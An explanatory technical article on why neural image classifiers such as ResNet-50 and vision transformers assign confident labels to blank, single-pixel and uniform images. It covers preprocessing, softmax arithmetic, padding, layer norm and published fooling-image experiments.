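# Why image classifiers give confident labels to blank and single-pixel images, and how input checks can prevent it

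## What a blank or one-pixel image becomes inside a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "goldfish" with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled. The standard kind has a closed label set, a fixed list of classes from which it must choose, with no option for "none of these", so it returns a label for every picture it can open, even a blank one. Blank and single-pixel images are common enough. People take photographs with the lens cap on and scan empty pages, and web designers have long used single-pixel files as invisible spacers and tracking markers. Any system that automatically labels a large store of files will process some of these images, and it will sometimes give them an absurd label with a high score.

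Suppose someone sends a one-pixel white PNG to ResNet-50, a network from 2015 that developers still use as a reference model. Its closed label set holds the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, starting with tench, goldfish and great white shark.

### From the file to the network's input

A decoder first unpacks the file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. For the white pixel, all three are 255. The decoder accepts any file that follows the rules of its format, including a one-pixel PNG.

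A transparent pixel would have been less predictable. Transparent files store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, which runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). A web browser or photo viewer uses it to mix the stored colour with whatever lies behind the picture:

displayed colour = alpha × stored colour + (1 − alpha) × background colour

When alpha is 0, the first term vanishes and only the background shows. *Transparent Image Layer Diffusion using Latent Transparency* (2024) points out that changing the stored colour then makes no difference to the displayed picture, but it can greatly affect a classifier. In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) examined 80 open-source and 20 commercial image-recognition systems and found that 98 of the 100 discarded the alpha values and kept the stored colours. The other two merged the picture with a black or a white background. Most image viewers show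 transparency as white, so a fully transparent pixel whose stored colour is black looks white to a person but reaches most classifiers as black.

There is no standard way to handle transparency when loading an image. *ImageReadMode*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, lists separate decoding modes for plain colour, colour with transparency, greyscale and "unchanged", and the developer chooses between them. The library has since deprecated this decoder in favour of a newer package, TorchCodec. When Floyd2yh (2024) proposed a change to how the library loads pictures, a maintainer rejected it because the library's standard processing steps expect three colour channels, not four. On another project's forum, someone replying to githubusersel's question, *What is impact on the image embedding result when the alpha channel is dropped*, recommended pasting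 the picture onto a background first. They said the right background depends on the picture, but guessed that white would be right more often than black.

The software then has to enlarge the single pixel, because ResNet-50 normally receives pictures 224 pixels square. According to PyTorch's *resnet50* page, the software resizes a picture to 256 pixels for the original version of the model, or 232 for a retrained version, and then cuts out the central 224 × 224 square. The resizing method, bilinear interpolation, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. Since there is only one old pixel, every new pixel gets its value, and one white pixel becomes 50,176 white pixels after the cut.

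A perfectly uniform white image, 3,000 pixels on each side, would end up as the same grid. After this step, it is impossible to tell from the grid whether the sender supplied one pixel or nine million, so any rule about file size has to be applied earlier. The model itself imposes no useful limit, since the same page gives its minimum input as one pixel by one pixel, although some commercial services set a higher minimum.

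A blank picture does not always stay blank when it is enlarged. Some models pad a picture to the required shape instead of cropping it, and the padding can be a different colour from the picture. In a forum thread, *RGBA -> RGB default background color vs padding color*, a developer noticed that the software for Pixtral, a multimodal model that takes images and text together and answers in text, places transparent pictures on white but pads with black by default. An empty transparent file could therefore gain a black frame, whose edge the model can respond to.

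The last step before the network is normalisation. The software divides the colour values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, and then subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, separately for each colour. For ResNet-50 the averages are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. White therefore becomes:

- red: (1 − 0.485) / 0.229 ≈ 2.25
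- green: (1 − 0.456) / 0.224 ≈ 2.43
- blue: (1 − 0.406) / 0.225 = 2.64

Black normalises to about −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80. A blank image reaches the network as zeros only if it is a particular dull brownish grey, and a white image is a uniform signal more than two standard deviations above that. White pixels are common in photos of bright snow or sky, but it is unusual for all 50,176 pixels in an image to be identical.

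These figures apply to only one model. According to PyTorch, users must preprocess images before using a trained model, and there is no standard way to do it. Two classifiers can therefore receive different numbers for the same white pixel, and their answers may differ for that reason alone.

### From the network's input to a confident label

The network passes the 150,528 numbers (three for each pixel) through its layers and produces 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one favours its class. A uniform image still produces all 1,000 logits, in part because the layers add learned offsets whatever the input.

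A formula called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. If z₁ to z_K are the logits for K classes, the confidence score for class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

where e is about 2.718. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Equal steps between the logits have become equal ratios between the scores: each class gets about 2.7 times as much as the next.

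Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and one logit is 10 higher than the other 999, which are all equal. In the softmax calculation, the highest class contributes e^10, or about 22,026, and the others contribute 1 each, so its score is 22,026 / 23,025, or about 0.957. If all 1,000 logits were equal, each class would score 0.001. A lead of 5 would give a score of only 0.13, and a lead of about 6.9 would give 0.5. Because the score rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of leads, a modest quirk in how a network responds to plain white can turn a low score into a near-certain one.

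Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the scores unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same confidence as logits of −98, −99 and −100. Even if a network sensibly gave a blank image very low logits for every class, softmax would discard that information and keep only how the classes compare with each other.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, note that softmax is the correct choice for the usual training objective, and that its output estimates the probability of each class given the picture. Because every training picture belonged to one of the 1,000 classes, the estimate assumes that one of them is right and divides all the probability among them. This assumption is harmless for a photograph of a fish but false for a white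 square, and the 0.957 depends on it.

Software usually reports the class with the highest score, and there is always one, even if it scores 0.0011 and the others score 0.001. A closed label set therefore guarantees that the white pixel gets a label, but not that the label has a high score.

### Services that score each tag separately

Many commercial services score each class separately, so the scores need not sum to one. A photograph can show a dog, grass and a fence at once, and a service that tags pictures for search should return all three. Microsoft says its Image Analysis service draws its tags from thousands of recognisable objects, living things, scenery and actions, and defines the confidence value as an estimate of a tag's likelihood.

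Developers usually compute these scores by applying the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to each logit separately. The logits 2, 1 and 0 now give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, a total of 2.11. Each score depends only on its own logit, so if every logit is −6, every tag scores about 0.002. A service that shows only tags above some threshold can then return an empty list, which ResNet-50 with softmax cannot do unless someone adds a cut-off.

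Scoring each class separately allows a classifier to return no label, but the network still has to produce low logits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) compares softmax with independent sigmoids on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network was tested on 10,000 samples of random noise, and any class with a probability above 0.5 counted as an error. With softmax, the network made an error on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes. With independent sigmoids, the error rate fell to 68%, but the average confidence on mistakes was still 87.9%. The networks were tiny by current standards, and random noise is a busier input than plain white, so the percentages do not carry over to a modern tagging service. The drop in errors is what one would expect from the arithmetic, but it is too small to treat separate scores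 as a cure.

### Degenerate inputs and their neighbours

The same 2014 paper calls noise pictures of this sort "degenerate inputs", meaning that a person would say they belong to none of the classes in the training set. That definition also covers a sharp photograph of an apple sent to a classifier of birds. For blank files, it is more useful to limit the term to valid image files that contain almost nothing to recognise, such as an image of one uniform colour or a single pixel.

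Adversarial examples differ from meaningless images that receive confident labels, though the same papers often discuss both. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as samples that an attacker has modified to change the model's prediction to one of the attacker's choosing while keeping them similar to the originals. A person would still label them correctly. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) distinguishes the two kinds of image by whether a human observer would assign them to a class.

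Researchers call meaningless pictures "fooling images" when a search procedure has designed them to score highly. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, start with an empty black canvas, change one randomly chosen pixel at a time, and keep only the changes that raise the score of a target class. They argue that this failure is in some respects worse than the failure on adversarial images, because the pictures are essentially empty and rarely contain anything relevant to the class at any point. A blank scan is also empty, but nobody has tuned it, so a confident label on it shows how the classifier behaves by default rather than what a search can find.

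*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier of bird species to illustrate the difference between an unfamiliar object and a damaged photograph. The classifier could respond to an apple by reporting that it found no birds, and to a badly blurred bird by reporting that there is a bird but the image quality is too low to identify it. The apple is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those the model was trained to handle, but it is still a recognisable object. The blurred bird belongs to a known class but has lost detail. A white pixel is also OOD, but it contains no object that more labels or a sharper lens could reveal.

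### What would count as a good answer

An error message is the simplest option. A program that sends a one-pixel file has most likely picked up a placeholder or a failed download by accident, and an error alerts the developer to the problem. For a blank scan, where the file is valid and the page really was empty, a reply such as "nothing recognisable" is more informative than an error. Returning no label, or saying that none can be given, is called abstention, and both replies to the bird classifier's user are forms of it.

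A classifier that must return probabilities can still respond sensibly to a blank image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* recommends scores near zero when each class has its own yes-or-no classifier, and a nearly even spread when the class probabilities must sum to 1. With 1,000 classes, each would get about 0.001. Hein and colleagues also consider low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier.

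When some classes are more common than others, the best estimate for a picture that carries no evidence is the class frequencies, not an even spread. For example, a factory camera might sort parts into "sound" and "faulty", where 95 parts in 100 are sound. If the camera fails and sends a black frame that has nothing to do with the part, a score of 0.95 for "sound" is correct for parts in general. But it is a bad inspection result, because it looks the same as a score for a part that the camera did see. A high score on a blank picture therefore does not by itself prove that the model has gone wrong, and a system that acts on such scores needs a way to abstain even if its probabilities are correct.

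The remaining good answer is an accurate description, such as the tag "white" for a white pixel. Microsoft defines a true positive for its own tagging service as a tag that matches the picture's actual content, and a false positive as a tag for something absent. By these definitions, "white" is a true positive and "dog" is a false positive. ResNet-50 cannot answer "white" because its 1,000 classes are things, not colours.

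Tags such as "paper", "snow" or "fog" are harder to judge. A close photograph of a sheet of paper can be uniformly white, so a person who saw only a white image could neither confirm nor rule out paper. A low score for "paper" would be reasonable, but the pixels don't contain enough information to justify a score of 0.95. For "cat", any score much above zero would make no sense.

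## Why a network answers confidently when the image shows nothing

Softmax turns a lead of 10 logits into a score of 0.957, but that does not explain why an image showing nothing gives any class a lead. The lead comes partly from the closed label set and partly from the network's learned offsets and the padding at the image's edges. Logits also tend to grow when an input gets larger, and plain colour can count as evidence for some classes. These explanations are compatible, and each covers a different part of the behaviour. They must also be consistent with good evidence that unfamiliar images often make networks less confident.

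### The forced choice

The closed label set explains why a blank scan gets a label, but not why the label's score is as high as it is. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) describes a related closed-set assumption, that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A blank scan violates this assumption.

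*Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) tested Inception-v4, a network with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 100 pictures of random noise. The network had to choose a label, but its confidence was very low. The top class, "kite", had an average score of 0.084, and the five highest classes together averaged 0.196. These scores are well above the 0.001 and 0.005 that an even spread would have given, but almost any cut-off would have rejected the label. The same network gave much higher scores to paintings, which also fall outside its classes, with 7 of 11 scoring above 0.5 for labels such as "coil", "poncho" and "spider web".

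Hein and colleagues trained three classifiers with ten classes each and tested them on smoothed random noise, generated the same way each time. The top score averaged 0.46 for the network trained on handwritten digits, 0.72 for the one trained on house numbers and 0.83 for the one trained on small colour photographs. The number of classes cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for all three, which made the lowest possible top score 0.1 in each case. The difference must come from what the networks learned or how they were built, and the last two shared a type of architecture.

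Giving a network a "none of these" option can help it avoid confident wrong labels. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic-light detector that scores 3,600 locations in a picture, with "background" as one of the options. When they gave it an all-zero input, it chose "background" at every location, presumably because it had seen a lot of road, sky and wall during training, all of which counted as background. However, in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note that there is no guarantee a network will choose an ordinary "none" class for unfamiliar inputs.

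### A plain image inside a convolutional network

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which means that it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, adds up the results and adds an offset. On a uniform picture, every position away from the edge covers the same values, so the filter gives the same result everywhere:

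output = r × S_r + g × S_g + b × S_b + offset

Here r, g and b are the picture's normalised red, green and blue values, and S_r, S_g and S_b are the sums of the filter's weights for each colour. The arrangement of the weights within the filter does not affect its output on a plain picture. A filter that detects vertical edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, which roughly cancel, so it produces little more than its offset. Filters that respond to overall brightness or colour have sums well away from zero, and they carry nearly all of the picture's signal.

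For example, a filter's red weights might sum to 0.4, its green and blue weights might each sum to zero, and its offset might be 0.1. White has a normalised red value of about 2.25, so the filter's output is 0.4 × 2.25 + 0.1 = 1.0. Black, at about −2.12, gives −0.75, and the mean grey, at 0, gives 0.1. The network then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output for black becomes 0 and the other two stay the same. White and black images therefore activate different sets of filters from the first layer onwards, and there is no reason to expect them to get the same label.

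The grey case is the simplest, because r, g and b are all zero and only the offsets remain. The nearest colour that an ordinary file can store is red 124, green 116 and blue 104, which normalises to within about 0.01 of zero. In ResNet-50 the offsets come mainly from batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each filter's output by amounts fixed during training. Each later layer combines the constants it receives and adds its own offsets, so the final 1,000 logits are fixed numbers determined by the network alone. Every file of this grey, whatever its original size, would get the same label with the same score.

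Padding can create edges even when the picture has none. A filter centred on the outermost pixel extends beyond the picture, and most convolutional networks fill the missing positions with zeros. Around a white picture, the values drop from more than 2 to 0 at the border, so the first layer receives a bright square surrounded by grey. A mean-grey picture matches the padding, so the first layer's input has no edge. But that layer's offsets make its output non-zero, so an edge appears when the second layer pads that output with zeros.

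Alsallakh and colleagues observed this in the traffic-light detector. With the all-zero input, the first layer's average output was constant. The second layer's output was also constant, except for a one-pixel border that was lower on the left and higher on the other three sides. The border thickened from layer to layer and had begun to spread inwards by the eighth. When the padding repeats the values at the edge, a constant input stays constant throughout the network, which confirms that the zero padding causes the border. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) also describes the effect of padding as a persistent pattern in a network's features.

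These borders can change results on real photographs. In one road scene, a visible traffic light scored only 7% because it lay in a band affected by the padding, and shifting the picture up or down restored a high score. The usual 224-pixel input also makes the padding lopsided in ResNets, because the network uses the zeros only at the top and left wherever it shrinks its grid. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on 225-pixel inputs, which avoid this problem, its accuracy rose from 75.65% to 76.01%. The gain on photographs is small because most objects are near the centre, but a plain picture has no object to outweigh the border's effect.

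The colour of a blank area also matters. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared networks that received pictures surrounded by a black, white or average-coloured canvas. With black, most filters responded more strongly to the canvas than to the picture, while with the other two colours the reverse was mostly true. In the last convolutional layer, the responses to the black canvas resembled edge detectors at various angles. The networks had to mark out regions by their location, a task in which detecting borders helps, so an ordinary classifier may show a weaker effect.

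Offsets and padding explain why a blank picture gets a repeatable label and why that label can change with the picture's colour, but not how large the top class's lead will be. The offsets could add up to a lead of 10 or 0.1, and ordinary training does little to prevent either, because a training set of photographs contains few if any plain grey squares.

### Scaling an input until the network is certain

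Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large family of networks, leads can grow without limit. Their theorem covers networks made of linear steps and ReLU, including convolutional ones. For any input, some of the network's units are on and others are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network reduces to one linear formula, z = Vx + a, where x is the input, V holds a row of slopes for each class and a holds the offsets. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula, which makes the network a piecewise affine function.

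Multiplying x by a growing number α moves the input in a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the input cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually stay in one. From then on, each logit is α times a fixed slope plus a fixed offset. The logit with the largest slope grows relative to all the others at a constant rate, so the softmax score of its class approaches 1. Theorem 3.1 states that, for almost any input, a large enough α brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Its only assumption is that no two classes have identical slopes within a region.

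A network with one input, x, and one hidden unit is enough to show this. In this example, the hidden unit computes h = max(0, x − 1), class A has the logit h, and class B always has the logit 2. The training data lay between 0 and 5.

| Input x | h | Lead of A over B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
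| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 8 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 21 | 20 | 18 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000002 |

An input of 21 is far outside the training data, yet it gets a much higher score than any input inside it. When x is negative, the hidden unit is off, so both logits have a slope of zero and the scores stay at 0.12 and 0.88 however far x falls. The theorem excludes this case because the slopes are identical. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this exception in a normally trained network, where many units feed every class.

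Adjusting the scores afterwards does not help. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a network less confident, but a larger α will still reach the same score. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the analysis to more elaborate measures of uncertainty and finds that these also approach fixed values as the inputs become extreme.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to pictures, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For example, after normalisation, a uniform light grey with all three colours at 0.6 can be scaled up by a factor of only about 3 before its blue value passes that of white. The theorem guarantees that some factor produces a confident label, but that factor could be much larger than 3.

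The researchers multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise by a factor α, which they increased until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for the ten-class photographs, 9.9 for a hundred-class version and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled pictures had pixel values outside the permitted range, so in a further test they brought the values back into it. The network was still more than 95% confident about between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting pictures.

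This further test is close to a test on blank images. If values above the permitted maximum are reduced to it, about 88% of the colour values end up at the maximum at a factor of 8.1. The picture is then mostly white with scattered coloured specks, and a residual network trained on photographs almost always labelled such pictures with high confidence. The networks tested were small and worked on pictures about 30 pixels wide, so the result makes it plausible, but does not establish, that larger networks also give near-white pictures high scores.

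A blank image may not even be far from the training data. If normalised photographs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each of their 150,528 values, a mean-grey picture lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 from a typical photograph. Two unrelated photographs both vary around the average, so they lie about √2 times as far apart, at 549. By this measure, the grey picture is closer to most photographs than they are to one another. It is also at the origin, so multiplying it by α leaves it unchanged. A white picture is farther away, at about 1,025 from a typical photograph. The theorem therefore doesn't explain a confident label on mean grey, though it may help explain one on white.

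Hein and colleagues also proved that not every classifier behaves like this. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input with stored examples, and the influence of each example fades with distance:

logit for class k = sum over the examples of w_k × e^(−γ × distance²)

The weight w_k depends on the class and the example, and γ sets how fast the example's influence fades with distance. With a single example of weight 5 for class A, γ = 1 and a logit of 0 for class B, class A scores 0.99 at distance 0, 0.86 at distance 1, 0.52 at distance 2 and 0.50 at distance 3. Far from every example, all the logits approach zero, so the scores approach an even spread. Unlimited confidence is therefore a property of ReLU networks, not of classifiers in general. But an RBF network working on raw pixels would give no special protection against a mean-grey image, because that image isn't far away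 in the sense the proof requires.

### Plain colour as evidence

A blank picture has a colour and a smooth surface, and both may have been useful clues in training. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues report finding such a clue by accident while tracing a neural network's scores back to the pixels responsible for them. They had adapted the network to recognise 20 kinds of object. For some photographs of aeroplanes, the pixels that mattered most lay along the top and bottom edges, where there was no aeroplane.

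The cause was the way the software made pictures square. It scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the empty strips by repeating the border pixels, and kept the central 227 × 227 square. Most aeroplane photographs have sky at the top and bottom, so the repeated pixels formed smooth blue strips. The network had learned to associate these strips with aeroplanes.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the average "aeroplane" score the most, and a random plain colour lowered it less. On some 4,700 photographs without the "aeroplane" label, strips of a suitable constant colour raised the score, while noise, mirrored content and cropping lowered it. The rise was larger for strips at the top and bottom than for strips at the sides, as expected if the network had learned from sky.

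An older type of classifier in the same study, based on hand-designed image features, depended even more on plain backgrounds. It responded to uniform areas in the upper half of the picture, and any object in front of them lowered its score for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that it had learned "uniform image background" instead of the intended class. Such a classifier would probably give an entirely blue picture a very high score for "aeroplane".

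They did not test an entirely blank picture, and they reported changes in the score, not final confidence levels. The network also scored each class separately, so a higher score for "aeroplane" did not lower the others. In a softmax classifier, "aeroplane" would have to share the total probability with every other class that often appears against a plain background, such as birds and kites against the sky or shop products photographed on white.

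Other evidence suggests that surface appearance affects confidence. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) groups ImageNet photographs by the class a network predicts and identifies the most common texture in each group. Average confidence was highest when that texture was present, with a difference of up to 40%. These photographs of real objects also contained other clues, so the figure does not show how the texture alone would affect confidence.

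Colour evidence, unlike offsets, can explain why the label on a blank picture might make some sense, such as "aeroplane" for blue. It could also produce a large lead if a colour appeared with one class much more often than with the others. It predicts little for mean grey, which appears in many kinds of scene.

### Evidence that networks fall back on a guess

However, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks often become less confident as their inputs grow stranger. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards one constant answer. This answer was usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that means the class frequencies in the training set, which are about 0.001 each for ImageNet.

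They tested the idea on eight datasets with several kinds of change, including added noise, blur, sketches and artistic renditions. For each test set, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant guess.

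To find out why, Kang and colleagues measured the signals inside the networks. After training, the weights in each layer respond mainly to a small number of patterns that the training pictures share. Unfamiliar pictures produce features that mostly don't match these patterns, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the offsets account for a growing share of the output. The researchers calculated that if the features in one of the last layers were exactly zero, a network would return values close to the class frequencies. They also found the same shrinkage in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when they gave it sketches and renditions.

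This resembles the grey picture in which only offsets remain, except that Kang and colleagues removed the signal near the end of the network, so only the last few offsets affected the result. With a grey picture, the signal is missing from the start, and each layer's offsets pass through all the later layers, along with the borders that the padding creates. Kang and colleagues' result therefore makes a low score on grey more likely but does not guarantee it.

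It also doesn't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the theorem lets inputs grow without limit, whereas the mathematical part of Kang and colleagues' work limits their size. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) offers a similar reconciliation: in problems with few dimensions, unfamiliar data easily fall into regions of high confidence, but more complex tasks and deeper networks encourage uncertainty. A demonstration with one input number, like the table above, therefore exaggerates the danger for a large image classifier.

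The experiments are harder to reconcile than the theories. Both groups trained residual networks on the same set of photographs, which had ten classes, and tested them with noise. Kang and colleagues added increasing noise to pictures of cars and saw the scores approach the class frequencies, 0.1 each. Hein and colleagues' network gave pure noise an average top score of 0.83. The type of noise may explain the difference. Hein and colleagues blurred their noise and then stretched its contrast, which produces broad blotches that might resemble parts of objects, while ordinary added noise is fine-grained. Whatever the cause, a picture's unfamiliarity does not determine how confident the network will be.

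Kang and colleagues report two exceptions of their own. Adversarial examples made the internal signals larger and moved the outputs away from the constant guess. Corrupting scattered pixels had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its age estimates rose, whereas blurring the photographs moved them back towards the constant guess. They suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles, which would make this another case of surface appearance acting as evidence.

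The blur test came closest to using a blank picture, since extreme blurring leaves a single colour. Its result suggests that a network would have low confidence on a blank image. But the network in the test estimated a number and its uncertainty instead of choosing a label, and the images were not blurred enough to become uniform.

A classifier that falls back on class frequencies still chooses a label rather than abstaining. Kang and colleagues set up a ten-class task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. Choosing a label without any information scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network trained to predict these points abstained more often as its inputs became less familiar, because the constant guess it fell back on favoured abstaining. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because its training didn't include that option.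 When some classes are more common than others, the constant guess can even be confident, as with the factory camera's black frame.

These explanations predict different results for a series of plain images running from mean grey to white. If growing signals are the main cause, the score should climb, but if the network falls back on a constant guess, the score should stay low throughout. If the network treats colour as evidence, the label should depend on the hue, so a series running from grey to blue should end with a different label from the series that ends in white.

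### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no sliding filters. A typical one cuts a 224 × 224-pixel picture into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, converts each into a list of numbers (a vector) and adds another vector that marks its position. In a uniform picture all the squares are identical, so their vectors differ only by position. If the picture is mean grey, the vectors again contain only learned constants. The later layers use no zero padding, so they do not produce the spreading borders seen in a convolutional network.

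The difference that matters most for confidence is layer normalisation, or layer norm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Multiplying the vector by ten also multiplies its average and standard deviation by ten, so the result does not change and the signal stops growing. Rashid and colleagues point out that a network with layer norm therefore has bounded logits and cannot reach unlimited confidence on distant inputs. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, does not provide this protection because it subtracts and divides by values fixed in training, so an extreme input stays extreme.

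Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a stronger result for idealised, infinitely wide networks. Without layer norm, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. A single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a bound that depends on the training data. They also trained small real networks on simple curves. Outside the training range, networks without layer norm continued the local trend indefinitely, while those with it soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since some weights that fit the data equally well would still give arbitrarily large outputs. The proof also applies to networks that predict a number, not to softmax classifiers.

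Layer norm bounds the logits, which keeps the score from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but the score can still be high enough that any user would read it as certainty. Suppose that the last vector in a transformer has 768 entries. Leaving aside the learned scale and offset, layer norm fixes its length at √768, or about 27.7. If the weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, one class's logit can exceed the other's by at most 27.7 × 0.5, or about 13.9. With 1,000 classes, a logit that is 13.9 higher than all the others gives a score of 0.999.

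Layer norm does seem to limit confidence on ordinary inputs, at least in language models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that versions of the language model GPT-2 without layer norm were markedly more overconfident than the originals. The original model has a few units that raise or lower all its logits together. Softmax ignores a shift that all logits share, so these units can affect confidence only through layer norm, which shrinks the rest of the vector when they enlarge it. Without layer norm, the units largely lost their effect on confidence.

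When Kang and colleagues trained two small image networks with layer norm, unfamiliar inputs still produced similar patterns of shrinking signals. Layer norm might also have been expected to interfere with the drift towards a constant guess, because it enlarges small vectors as readily as it shrinks large ones. Their only transformer was a text model that processed product reviews, so their finding doesn't cover vision transformers. Ziomek and colleagues didn't test a vision transformer on a plain image either.

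For these models, then, the argument from unlimited scaling is the weakest of the four explanations. The idea that the network falls back on a guess is plausible but untested on blank images. Layer norm does least to weaken the explanation based on colour, because it removes a vector's length but largely keeps its direction, where a network can store the association between smooth blue and aeroplanes.

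## Experiments with images that people cannot read

In most of the best-known experiments on meaningless images, researchers either searched for an image that a network would label with high confidence or stripped a real photograph down to the pixels the network relied on. Few used blank files. A successful search proves that a confident mistake exists and gives some idea of how little it takes to produce one, but it doesn't measure how often files created by accident will cause the same mistake.

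### Searching for a high score

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term "fooling images". They attacked two convolutional networks: LeNet, trained on the handwritten digits of a collection called MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. Their evolutionary search stored one image per class, the best found so far, and repeated four steps:

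1. Pick one of the stored images at random.
2. Make a small random change to it.
3. Run the changed image through the network and read its score for every class.
4. For each class where it beats the stored image, store it instead.

The search needs only the classifier's scores, not its weights. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with two ways of representing an image. The first stored each pixel's colour values as separate numbers that started out random and changed independently, so the resulting images looked like television static. The second used a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position. A single change to this small network could alter the whole image, so the results had stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

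On the digits, the static and patterned images both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the static images had a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to AlexNet's median of 86.7% on photographs that it labelled correctly.

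Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which does require access to the network's weights. This method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for a chosen class, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats. They started from the average ImageNet colour with very faint noise and continued until the network was 99.99% confident. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. The starting point was close to the mean-grey image whose logits come only from a network's offsets, so a search that starts near this image can reach near-certainty for many different classes. The grey image itself cannot have scored highly for all of them, because softmax scores sum to one.

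Gupta and colleagues repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, then tried their own search, which starts from a black canvas. They allowed it 50,000 attempts per class. The table shows the median confidence for each method, with the two older searches run for their original length.

| Network | Patterned images | Static | Black canvas | Canvas pixels changed |
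|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The AlexNet figures are close to those from 2014. For ResNet-50, about 630 pixels were changed, or 1.25% of a 224 × 224 canvas, and the rest stayed black. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool, both with static and when starting from the black canvas. Its layer norm evidently does not prevent a score above 99%.

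These images are nearly empty, but a completely black image can score above 0.5 for at most one of the 1,000 classes. For the other 999, most of the confidence must have come from the search that produced the images. A blank scan with a few hundred specks of dust has not been optimized by a search.

### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by adding an extra class for fooling images, retraining the network and running the search again. With LeNet they did this repeatedly, adding the latest fooling images each time. The extra class made up about a quarter of the fifteenth network's training set, but the search still found fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15%.

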